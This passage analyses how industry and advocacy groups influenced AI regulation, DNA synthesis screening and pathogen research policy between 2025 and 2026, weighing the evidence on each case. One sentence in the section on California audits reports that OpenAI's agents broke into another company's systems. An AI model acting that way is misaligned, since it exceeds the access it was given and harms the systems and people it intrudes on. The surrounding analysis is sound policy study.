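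| July 2026 | Proposed statement by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | FTC sought public comment |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act in the House | Co-sponsor is rewriting it |

The 99–1 vote in July 2025 was a clear defeat for the companies that had lobbied for the moratorium, but not all 99 senators opposed them. Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it once he lacked the votes to keep it.

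The decisive step came when Republican senator Marsha Blackburn withdrew from a compromise she had negotiated with Cruz. AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) also describes her as instrumental in the defeat. AI safety groups had campaigned against the moratorium, so the claim that they stopped it passes a hoop test, but so does the same claim about state attorneys general, children's groups and musicians. Blackburn said she was concerned about children, creators and conservatives, and she represents Tennessee, where the music industry is a big employer. Children's groups and musicians are therefore more plausible causes of her decision than people worried about catastrophic risk.

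The industry was also divided. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued publicly against the moratorium, while OpenAI had asked the White House to override state laws.

House Republican leaders next tried to put preemption into the defence bill. In *The federal government is becoming an agent of AI chaos*, Kleinman attributes this move to a handful of Silicon Valley executives. After that attempt also failed, the leaders were considering by March 2026 whether to add preemption to a package of children's online safety bills, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption of State AI Laws*. The choice of bills suggests they knew preemption could not pass on its own.

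Trump's December 2025 order gave supporters of preemption part of what Congress had refused them. It created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (Butler, 2025), by the head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. The task force existed by January, but by May the Commerce Department's list of offending laws and the FTC's statement had both stalled, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

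In July the FTC asked for comments on a statement that federal law implicitly overrides conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) recounts that Colorado had already replaced that act in May with a law based on notices to consumers, after xAI and the Justice Department sued. EPIC said the new law lacked many important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have hastened the change, but no court had ruled, and Governor Jared Polis had voiced doubts about the original law when he signed it in 2024.

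The companies' best argument for preemption is the cost of following many different laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports CCIA's estimate that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Some $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate is mostly a growth forecast that depends on CCIA's own assumptions. CCIA also asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill in May 2026, but he signed it.

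In June 2026 two members of Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft bill that would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models, but let them keep regulating how people use AI. In return, large developers would have had to hire licensed auditors every six months and face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

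The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reports. On 19 November, Trahan proposed turning this into "floor preemption", which would leave stronger state laws in force. That would do little to help a developer that wants to escape California's rules.

Trahan made the change 16 days after Democrats won both chambers of Congress, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The timing suggests that the election gave her more bargaining power, though safety and privacy groups had been asking all along for stronger state laws to survive. As of early December, Congress has passed no statute that broadly overrides state AI laws.

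### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act lets developers of general-purpose models show compliance by following a code of practice. Independent experts drafted the code with comments from nearly 1,000 participants, including companies, academics and campaigners. The experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and the final text in July 2025.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, complained that model developers got separate workshops with the code's drafters. Other participants had fewer chances to speak and relied mostly on written comments. This is good evidence of unequal access. The critics also pointed to cuts in the text. For example, the third draft moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the list of risks that every signatory had to assess to an optional list. The final code requires signatories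 to consider risks to fundamental rights but names only four risks that all of them must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

Company pressure could explain the change, but so could the Act itself, which ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Discrimination may not fit that definition, because simple systems can discriminate too. The drafters also included researchers known for their work on catastrophic risk, who may have prioritized those risks without company pressure. The US government lobbied against the code as well. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need the drafters' notes or dated comments that show who first proposed the change.

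Safety advocates also had successes. The code kept a requirement, with exceptions, for outside evaluation of the riskiest models, despite companies' objections. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company could sign without liking the code, because the Act's duties apply either way and signatories get a simpler way to show compliance.

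### Policy staff paid by philanthropists

Safety funders also have ways of getting access to policymakers. In October 2023, Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit funded largely by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), was paying the salaries of fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Some of the fellows worked on AI legislation. Critics said the programme directed Congress toward speculative catastrophes and away from present harms such as discrimination. They also said that licensing, which some people in the funder's network favoured, would protect leading developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, to which the funder had ties.

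Horizon replied that it did not choose fellows for their policy views or direct their work, and that the fellows answered to their host offices. Open Philanthropy denied that it was trying to help AI companies. Both sides could be partly right, because a fellow may get no instructions and still bring concerns that the funder shares, especially if people with those concerns are more likely to apply.

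Wei and colleagues cite reporting that Google and Microsoft also helped fund congressional staffers who worked on AI. The former staffer they interviewed said that more technical expertise sometimes makes an office less likely to choose the most extreme forms of regulation. That might be because the staff understand the technology, because they share the industry's assumptions, or both. A critic who infers bias from who pays a fellow's salary should make the same inference about these staffers.

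Think tanks raise the same problem. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND, a research organisation that had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, had helped draft parts of President Biden's executive order on AI. RAND said its work was independent. If its staff did help draft the order, they influenced policy more directly than they would have through a meeting or a public comment, though Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Wei was a RAND fellow when he and his colleagues did their interviews, and gifts to RAND funded their study. The study examined only harmful influence by companies, so it can't show whether safety funders have less influence than companies do.

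A fair test would compare congressional offices that received a fellow with similar offices that applied but did not get one. If fellows change policy, offices with fellows should later sponsor different AI bills from those without, and the difference should be largest on subjects the fellows worked on. No one seems to have published such a comparison. The critics have shown that philanthropists bought access for people who often share their concerns, but not that any law would have been different without the fellows.

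### Audits in California and the White House accord

On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which set standards for independent AI auditors. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said that industry could not "simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Neither law requires developers to get audited, despite that headline. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that AB 1405 requires auditors to register from 2029, while SB 813 lets the state approve verification organisations that choose to apply. An audit can help a company reduce its legal liability.

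The Business Software Alliance opposed both bills because it did not want a separate Californian system. OpenAI announced its support on the day Newsom signed them and asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" national safety requirements, Xinhua reported. OpenAI gave up little by supporting these two laws, since most of the duties fall on auditors. Nine days after signing the bills, Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up the new system. His order raises the possibility of placing outside verifiers inside leading AI companies, so OpenAI's position on it would be more informative.

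OpenAI's request for national rules could have several motives. The company opposed SB 1047 partly because it wanted Congress to regulate AI instead of the states, and the request is consistent with that position. It may sincerely want binding rules after its agents broke into another company's systems in July. It may also expect a federal law to replace stricter state laws, though this would be much less likely if OpenAI supported a mandatory federal law that left those state laws in place.

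On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised internal controls on its models, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent committee of its board. The controls should cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

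*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary. Five leading developers promised outside audits soon after California's legislators dropped an audit requirement from SB 53 in 2025 and New York dropped one from the RAISE Act in March 2026. The most likely reason is that an audit is less threatening when the company chooses the auditor, the report goes to its own board, and no regulator can fine it. But the hacking incidents of 2026 had also made safety failures harder to dismiss. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes a line in the accord that it "may make sense to codify these steps" over time. The signatories' lobbying for or against a bill to do so will be better evidence of their motives than their signatures.

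### Do companies back rules they helped to write?

Companies have a mixed record of endorsing rules whose text they managed to change. If taking part in drafting made companies support the result, they would usually endorse such rules.

| Rule | What companies obtained | Their position afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Anthropic won several amendments | Anthropic thought the benefits probably outweighed the costs; OpenAI stayed opposed |
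| SB 53 | Legislators dropped audits and narrowed incident reports | Anthropic endorsed it; some trade groups stayed opposed |
| AB 2013 | Industry won some narrower wording | xAI sued |
| EU code | Developers had special workshops with the drafters | Most leading developers signed; Meta refused |

The claim is true of Anthropic in California, but Anthropic endorsed SB 53 only after legislators had removed the audit requirement. Its support for SB 1047 was also conditional from the start, so the amendments look more like conditions of its support than evidence that it wrote the bill. Wiener's concessions gained him a useful ally but did not prevent the veto of SB 1047.

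Whether a company already does what a rule requires seems to be a better predictor of whether it will support the rule. The former congressional staffer in Wei and colleagues' study said that large companies may want the law to require their existing practices so that competitors have to follow them too. SB 53 fits this explanation well because Anthropic already published a safety framework. Suppose such a framework costs $10 million a year to run and the law adds $1 million in paperwork. A company that already has a framework would pay $1 million more, while a large rival without one would pay $11 million more.

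Anthropic's support could still be sincere. A company that adopted a safety framework because it feared catastrophe would support the same law as one that wanted to raise its rivals' costs. The two companies would disagree about a rule that required both to do more than they do now, such as an audit by someone the government chooses.

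## Case histories of DNA synthesis and pathogen research rules

Companies that make DNA to order have gone further than Anthropic did in California. Many already screen their orders, and several have endorsed a federal bill that would let the government audit them and take them to court if they fail. Disputes over dangerous pathogen research also don't fit the usual picture of industry against regulation, because companies hardly take part in them. Most of the lobbyists on both sides are scientists, and the main agency that oversees the research also pays for it.

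### From voluntary screening to the 2024 framework

In synthesis screening, a DNA seller compares a customer's order with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins. If part of the order matches, the seller looks into the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to make it. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to 2002, when researchers made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. Gerhard's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing* describes a second scare in 2006, when a *Guardian* reporter bought parts of the smallpox genome by mail. Leading sellers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common protocol for checking orders and customers, keeping records and alerting the authorities.

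The first federal guidance, in 2010, was also voluntary. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Jason Gammack calls the consortium's approach useful but "largely an honor system". Gammack is chief executive of Ansa Biotechnologies, which makes DNA to order and screens it.

The Biden administration instead put the duty on customers. Laboratories with federal life sciences funding would have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from suppliers that followed the federal screening framework, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, part of the federal health department. Suppliers vouched for their own compliance.

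President Trump's order of 5 May 2025 on biological research gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework. They took 18 months, and in the meantime it seemed unclear which rules applied. A California Legislature analysis noted that the order did not explicitly rescind the framework, but Pennsylvania State University's website described it as paused. In October 2026, Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, still expected a stricter stage to begin on 13 October. Companies would then have had to detect sequences with dangerous functions, even if they resembled nothing on a government list. Ram complained that the promised guidance on how to do this had not appeared.

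There is no sign that DNA companies asked for this gap. Companies that screened orders could lose business because of it, since the framework steered federally funded customers toward them. The change of administration explains the gap better, because the same order replaced Biden's policy on pathogen research.

### What S. 3741 would require

In January 2026, Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced S. 3741, the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). The bill would make the Commerce Department write binding screening rules within a year. Regardless of who funds the customer, the rules would apply to anyone, American or foreign, who makes and sells synthetic DNA or RNA to people in the United States, and to anyone who sells them synthesis machines.

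Sellers would have to screen every order against a government list of sequences of concern, verify customers' identities, and confirm that they had a legitimate purpose. They would also need to be able to submit information about suspicious orders to a shared system. The system is meant to catch split orders, in which a buyer gets short pieces of a dangerous sequence from several companies and joins them later.

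The government would audit sellers and test them at random intervals, for example by placing disguised orders for dangerous sequences. A seller that failed would get a grace period to fix the problem and could then lose its approved status, after which nobody who receives federal funds could buy from it. The attorney general could also sue, for up to $750,000 from a company or $500,000 from an individual. The text is unclear about whether that limit applies to each bad order or to the whole case, which matters a lot to a company that earns millions from customers who dislike being screened. Even if the limit covers the whole case, a court could order the company to stop.

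Some of the bill's clauses would reduce the burden on sellers and researchers. Universities with good records could get faster reviews, and the rules would exempt clearly harmless products from customer checks. The bill would also set up a "sandbox" at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for testing biosecurity tools and ways of governing biotechnology.

The bill does not explicitly require companies to keep order records for a set period. It would replace voluntary federal guidelines, but it has no clause overriding state laws.

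### Who supports the bill and who objects

*Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, 2026) lists endorsements from the DNA makers Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, and from Ginkgo Bioworks, which engineers organisms for other companies. Aclid, which also endorsed the bill, sells screening software and would gain customers from a mandate. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) praised the bill too, and noted that many leading US companies already followed such standards.

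In June 2026, two think tanks, the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) and the Institute for Progress, organised an open letter to legislators. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reproduces the letter and names its signatories, who included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI. The signatories asked Congress to use its current session to make screening and recordkeeping mandatory, and suggested that states consider requirements based on existing federal and industry guidelines.

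The letter contained a specific request to lawmakers, but publishing it was not a lobbying contact under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, which exempts material distributed to the public. A chief executive could therefore sign it without anything appearing on a disclosure form.

The letter is useful to a legislator mainly because its signatories disagree about so much else. Sayash Kapoor, a prominent critic of exaggerated claims about AI, signed alongside the heads of AI companies. But the number of names overstates the breadth of industry support, because four signatories work for Twist and three for Ansa. One of the Twist signatories, James Diggans, also chairs the gene synthesis consortium's board.

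AI executives gave up very little by signing, because DNA sellers would bear the cost of screening. If screening made it harder to turn a model's advice into a weapon, AI companies would also have a better argument against restrictions on their models. The executives may sincerely think that screening is the cheapest protection. Their positions on mandatory biosecurity tests of their own models would be a better guide to their motives than their signatures. The letter describes the evidence on AI's present biological risk as mixed, and also bases its case for screening on older concerns.

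Nobody seems to have organised a public campaign against S. 3741. Few companies that do not screen would want to argue in public for the right to sell smallpox DNA unchecked, but they could still ask a committee privately for delays or exemptions.

A milder alternative in Congress, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act (H.R. 3029), would have NIST develop voluntary standards with a consortium of companies and researchers. The House passed it in July 2026, according to the House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds House Passage of Bipartisan Biosecurity and Geothermal Legislation*. Support for H.R. 3029 does not imply opposition to the mandate in S. 3741, which would also need technical standards. *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, from AEI, a conservative think tank that favours universal screening, presents both bills as signs of progress.

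Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, names regulatory capture as one of the risks facing screening policy, although she works at the Johns Hopkins centre that praised the bill, S. 3741. The bill gives companies several ways to influence screening policy. It requires the Commerce Department to consult industry experts on the list of dangerous sequences, and it allows an independent organisation to run the system for detecting split orders. If the large sellers controlled that organisation, they could choose technical requirements that suited their own software.

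### Security or a level field?

DNA companies openly say they want mandatory screening both to prevent an attack and to hold cheaper rivals to the same rules. Gammack writes that screening is costly, delays some orders and occasionally means turning away revenue, while "providers that skip screening may win the order". Twist's chief executive, Emily Leproust, similarly distinguishes good sellers from bad ones in a remark quoted in *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2025* (2026), a brief from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI).

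Suppose a company that ships 100,000 orders a year spends $600,000 on screening and loses $200,000 in profit on orders it refuses or delays. A rival that skips screening has an advantage of $800,000 a year, or $8 an order. If a mandate costs the first company another $100,000 in audits but makes its rival screen too, the first company is much better off.

That calculation is enough to explain why companies want a law, but not why they started screening in 2009, when doing so gave their rivals an advantage. Concern about security would explain the early screening, and so would fear of scandal, because an attack using one company's DNA could bring harsh restrictions on them all. Gammack comes close to the second explanation when he warns that one provider's failure can undermine everyone else's work.

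The companies also support requirements that go beyond the consortium's voluntary protocol, including random tests, audits and the loss of approved status. Their support is better evidence of sincerity than Anthropic's support for SB 53, which mostly required what Anthropic was already doing. However, audits have fixed costs that fall hardest on small sellers. A compliance cost of $500,000 would be 0.25 percent of revenue for a company with $200 million in sales and 10 percent for one with $5 million. Ansa supports the bill despite being much smaller than Twist, which is some evidence against the idea that the mandate mainly protects the largest companies.

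The companies probably began screening to improve security or protect their reputations, and they now want a law partly because it would help them compete. Their response to a proposal that improved security but helped their smaller competitors would reveal more about their motives. For example, the government could give every small seller free screening software and pay for its audits. A company that cared only about its market share would have no reason to support that.

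The mandate might also do less to equalize competition than the companies hope. An overseas seller with no assets in the United States could ignore an American court and keep shipping to private customers unless customs officers stopped the packages.

### The November policy and the bill's status

On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced the 2024 framework with a new National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes its terms. Recipients of federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA) with NIST-verified software, verify customers, report flagged orders and keep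 records for at least eight years. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding and its eligibility for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

The policy gave the companies part of what they wanted. According to NTI, the preamble acknowledges that responsible sellers have had to compete with ones that skip safeguards, which is the companies' argument. But sellers that serve only private customers can still avoid screening, and a later president could revise the policy.

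The policy came five months after the June letter and includes the recordkeeping that the letter requested. This is weak evidence that the letter influenced the policy, because Trump had ordered a new policy a year before the letter, and the federal guidance of 2010 had already recommended keeping records for eight years. The evidence is also weak for ARI's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), which urged the White House science office to make the requirement cover whole organisations. Under the new policy, one researcher's violation can count against an entire institution, but Trump's order had included that provision in May 2025, two months before ARI asked for it.

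Biosecurity experts gave the policy a qualified welcome in comments to the journal *Science*, which *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relays. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thought the policy would make misuse harder, but worried that an attacker could order many pieces shorter than 50 nucleotides from different suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that people can alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch, and that the policy covers only new benchtop machines. Drew Endy of Stanford doubted that NIST would have the money to do all its new work in time.

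S. 3741 had not passed as of 12 November, when NTI asked Congress to combine it with a House bill, H.R. 10197. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) shows that members introduced the House bill on 31 August and sent it to the Energy and Commerce Committee. The voluntary-standards bill is pending in the Senate. Each of the three bills will expire unless it becomes law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and NTI is already aiming for early in the next Congress.

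The bill has support from the regulated industry, safety groups, AI companies and both parties, and no visible opposition, but it has gone almost a year without becoming law. Industry support is clearly not enough to pass a federal law. Hopkins lists congressional gridlock among the obstacles. Disagreement between committees and competition among similar bills may also have slowed the bill, and the November policy has probably made it seem less urgent.

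California acted sooner. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Gene synthesis equipment manufacturers and providers* (2026) analysed a May version of AB 1864 that required makers of benchtop machines to follow the 2024 federal framework. CalMatters' *AB 1864* (2026) records that the bill became law on 30 September, five weeks before the White House replaced the framework. The June letter's suggestion to states matches AB 1864's approach, but the May version predates the letter. Gammack credited California for acting but said that a patchwork of state rules would be hard to administer and easy to get around. S. 3741 would leave California's law in place, so it would not create the single set of national rules he wanted.

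### The bird flu dispute and the 2014 pause

People who disagree about pathogen research signed the June letter. They included several virologists as well as Richard Ebright and Bryce Nickels, co-founders of Biosafety Now, which advocates tighter limits on such research. Screening requires little of scientists beyond buying from approved sellers, but rules on gain-of-function research (experiments that give a biological agent new or stronger properties) can end a project.

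That dispute became public in 2011. Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had separately altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. In December the federal National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave out details that could help someone repeat the experiments. In January 2012 flu researchers announced a voluntary pause on such experiments, which lasted a year. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised papers and reversed itself, voting unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's, and the journals published both papers.

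The flu researchers were able to publish, and their critics won the first federal policy on dual-use research, which is research that could also be misused. The policy required agencies to review projects with 15 dangerous agents if they might produce any of seven kinds of result, such as making a pathogen spread more easily. The experiments themselves best explain the policy, since no laboratory accident or change of government preceded it. The board's reversal is harder to explain. Officially, it followed from the revised papers and new information, but one member, Michael Osterholm, complained that officials had arranged the meeting to produce that result.

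Laboratory accidents had much more influence in 2014. That summer the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) disclosed that it might have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax, and that it had shipped a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. Workers also found forgotten vials of smallpox on the National Institutes of Health (NIH) campus. In July the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and others formed the Cambridge Working Group, which called for a halt to experiments creating potential pandemic pathogens until somebody had assessed the risks. Virologists formed a rival group, Scientists for Science, which argued that such work was essential and that existing safeguards could manage the risk.

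In October the White House paused new funding for gain-of-function experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS and asked for a risk assessment. This was close to what the Cambridge group had requested. The announcement mentioned the recent accidents, but none of them had happened in a gain-of-function experiment. The accidents alone would explain better training and inspections at the CDC, but not why the government singled out this kind of research. The critics' campaign helps explain that, although critics had been making similar arguments since 2011 without getting a pause. Most likely, the accidents made officials willing to act and the campaign influenced what they did.

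### The policies of 2017 and 2024

The change of president in 2017 explains little about this policy. In January, days before Barack Obama left office, the White House issued guidance for replacing the pause. Under Trump, NIH lifted the pause that December, and the health department began to review proposals that might create or use an enhanced pandemic pathogen.

Researchers got their funding back, subject to an extra review. The critics had won a permanent procedure, but it affected only a handful of projects over the next few years. The department did not publish the reviewers' names, and NIH staff decided which proposals to send them. A lobbying scorecard that gave the critics a full point for "federal review" would not reflect how few projects it affected.

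The COVID-19 pandemic then gave the critics a much larger audience, because some scientists and intelligence agencies thought the virus might have come from a laboratory in Wuhan. In January 2023 the federal advisory board recommended reviewing more kinds of pathogen research. The same month, journals of the American Society for Microbiology published a defence of virology by more than 150 virologists, who warned that poorly designed rules could hold back work on vaccines and treatments. The society has an interest in the rules because many of its members depend on grants for such work, but they also know the most about it.

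Biosafety Now, founded in 2023, wanted an independent body to take over decisions from the agencies that fund the research. University associations such as the Council on Governmental Relations were less interested in virology and pressed for clear definitions and time to prepare. The Biden administration's policy of May 2024 covered more pathogens but left the final decisions with the funding agencies, and it gave universities a year to prepare. The research groups thus kept the arrangement that mattered most to them, but the agencies presumably also wanted to keep control.

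The dispute over the pandemic's origins probably did more than any campaign group to bring about the 2024 policy. It could have this effect without being settled, because a politician who thinks there is a one in four chance that research started the pandemic has a strong reason to tighten the rules.

### The 2025 order and the 2026 prohibition

Trump signed his order on 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect. The order stopped federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China and some other countries, suspended it elsewhere until a new policy was ready, and led NIH to halt some existing projects.

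A White House fact sheet linked the order to research on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan, which is strong evidence that the origins dispute was one cause. The change of government was another, since there is no reason to think a Democratic administration would have discarded its own policy the day before it took effect. Critics of the research also had good access. Gerald Parker ran the White House biosecurity office when Trump signed the order, and had chaired the advisory board when it recommended wider reviews in 2023. But under Hall and Deardorff's theory, campaigners should do well with officials who already agree with them, and these officials might have imposed a ban without any campaign.

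The replacement policy was almost 11 months late. NIH released it on 28 July 2026, with a date of 20 July. Mondaq summarises its requirements. The government will not fund research on a biological agent that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of the outcomes below, if significant harm to society could result:

- more harmful effects
- weaker immunity or less effective vaccines
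- resistance to treatment, or the ability to evade detection
- greater stability or easier spread
- a change in the hosts or tissues that the agent can infect
- greater susceptibility in a population
- the creation or reconstruction of an eradicated or extinct agent

Research that has only the potential to produce these outcomes can still get funding if an independent review body confirms that the ban does not cover it. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* also explains that purely computational work is mostly exempt, unless it involves a country or organisation on a restricted list.

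Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes NIH director Jay Bhattacharya's view that some categories of research are too risky to pursue. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who writes for Biosafety Now, largely agreed. In his essay on the policy, he welcomed the independent review body and a footnote that bans creating mirror organisms, hypothetical life forms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules. Scientists, including some who had hoped to create such organisms, had warned against them in *Science* in 2024, asking for limits on their own field as the DNA sellers had.

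Wain-Hobson also quotes the American Society for Microbiology's objection that "the definitions are broad, the penalty for violation is high". He replies that the seven categories are not new, because a 2004 National Academies report listed similar ones. That is true, but the society's complaint about breadth is stronger than he allows. The 2004 report proposed that experts review such experiments, and the 2012 policy required reviews only for 15 agents, whereas the new policy bans funding for the same kinds of result in any biological agent.

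| Group | Main request | Result in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Biosafety Now | An independent body to restrict experiments that could start a pandemic | Independent review and a funding ban, but no law against privately funded work |
| American Society for Microbiology | Narrow, clear definitions | Broad definitions that cover any biological agent |
| University associations | Clear duties and time to prepare | Written declarations by researchers, annual training and new review structures, with details to follow |

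Biosafety Now came closest to getting what it wanted. It had made much the same case before 2024 and got far less from an administration with different views, so its success does not show that it was the most persuasive group. The research societies may also have had some success. The policy allows faster reviews of potentially dangerous work during declared emergencies or when national security requires it, which partly addresses the microbiologists' concern about outbreaks. But defence and health officials had their own reasons to want that exception, and no public draft shows who proposed it.

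The hardest question for a laboratory is where "potential" ends and "substantial risk" begins. Under the policy, research has potential if experts would expect a "non-trivial" likelihood of one of the outcomes. Suppose a virologist thinks an experiment has a 3 percent chance of making a flu strain spread more easily. That is arguably non-trivial, so the project needs review, but a cautious university might call the risk substantial and refuse to submit it. If the university instead underestimates the risk, it could lose its federal funding.

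The agencies' guidance could settle much of this, so it is the research groups' best remaining chance to influence the policy. Agencies had up to 120 days to issue it, making the deadline 17 November if counted from the policy's date or 25 November if counted from its release. It is unclear whether they met either deadline. If the guidance defines "substantial risk" narrowly, the microbiologists will recover part of what they lost in July, although NIH would have its own reasons to prefer a narrow definition, which would avoid sending thousands of harmless projects for review.

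## Testing whether outside influence has restricted research

The American Society for Microbiology and Marc Lipsitch, who has long campaigned for stricter controls, are both worried about the 2026 pathogen policy. Lipsitch said it could turn out anywhere from too permissive to too restrictive, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

People often say of rules like these that a campaign or an industry used its influence to keep scientists from studying something. That is true only if influence caused the restriction and the restriction reduced or redirected research. Either can happen without the other, because scientists may easily get around a rule that a lobby won, and a rule that nobody lobbied for may end research in a field. Someone who is 60 percent confident that influence caused a restriction and 70 percent confident that the restriction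 affected research should be only 42 percent confident in the whole claim, if the two judgements are independent.

Process tracing can test what caused a restriction, as it did for the AI laws in California and New York, but testing the restriction's effect requires data on the research itself.

### Measuring the effect on research

The simplest method is to count papers before and after a restriction. But most fields grow, so a restricted field can publish more every year and still fall behind where it would have been. Difference-in-differences corrects for this by subtracting the change in a similar field that the restriction didn't affect. Here is an example with invented numbers of papers per year:

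| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted field | 100 | 90 | −10 |
| Comparison field | 100 | 130 | +30 |

The estimated effect is −10 − 30 = −40 papers a year. The restricted field shrank by only 10 papers, but its output is 31 percent below the 130 papers expected if it had grown like the comparison field.

The method assumes that the two fields would have kept growing at the same rate without the restriction. Researchers can check whether they grew at the same rate before it, but not whether they would have continued to. The method also assumes that the comparison field did not gain from the restriction. If 10 of that field's 130 papers came from scientists who had left the restricted field, it would have grown by only 20 papers without them, and the true shortfall is 30 rather than 40.

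Grant records show a change sooner than papers do, because papers can appear years after the money arrives. Grant records miss proposals that scientists never wrote, but surveys can find some of those. For *The Chilling Effect* (2008), the sociologist Joanna Kempner surveyed scientists whose federal grants had come under political attack in 2003, after a conservative religious group circulated a list of them. About half of the 82 respondents said they now left controversial words out of their applications, and about a quarter had dropped whole topics, even though Congress had not cut their grants. Angry scientists may be more likely to answer such a survey, so it's better to ask what they stopped doing and when than whether they think a policy is harmful.

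### Stem cells, anthrax and guns

In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell* recounts that researchers disagreed about whether this set the United States back. The most careful test is by Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*. They took 16 important early papers on these cells and counted the later papers that cited them, separately for American and foreign researchers. They did the same for 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. Both fields grew out of American breakthroughs in 1998. They then tested whether Americans had fallen further behind foreigners in stem cells than in RNA interference.

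American follow-on work was 59 percent below the expected level in 2002–2003 and 29 percent below it in 2004–2007, and by 2007 the gap was no longer statistically detectable. Researchers at the top 25 universities recovered almost completely, and work with foreign partners was less affected than purely American work. Furman and colleagues conclude that well-connected scientists found other funding or worked with colleagues in countries with looser rules.

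They chose RNA interference as their main comparison rather than animal and adult stem cells, because scientists who lost access to embryonic cells could switch to animal or adult ones. The pattern was similar when they used neighbouring articles from the same journals as the comparison, so the result is less likely to depend on something peculiar to RNA interference.

The timing is harder to explain. Bush announced the policy in August 2001, and papers in this field take six months to a year to appear, yet American work was already 51 percent below the expected level that year. Furman and colleagues attribute the early drop to uncertainty after the 2000 election. That is plausible, but it means the study measures the effect of changed expectations as well as the effect of the rule. Bush's policy provided the first federal money for this research, so it was a restriction only compared with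 what scientists had expected under President Clinton.

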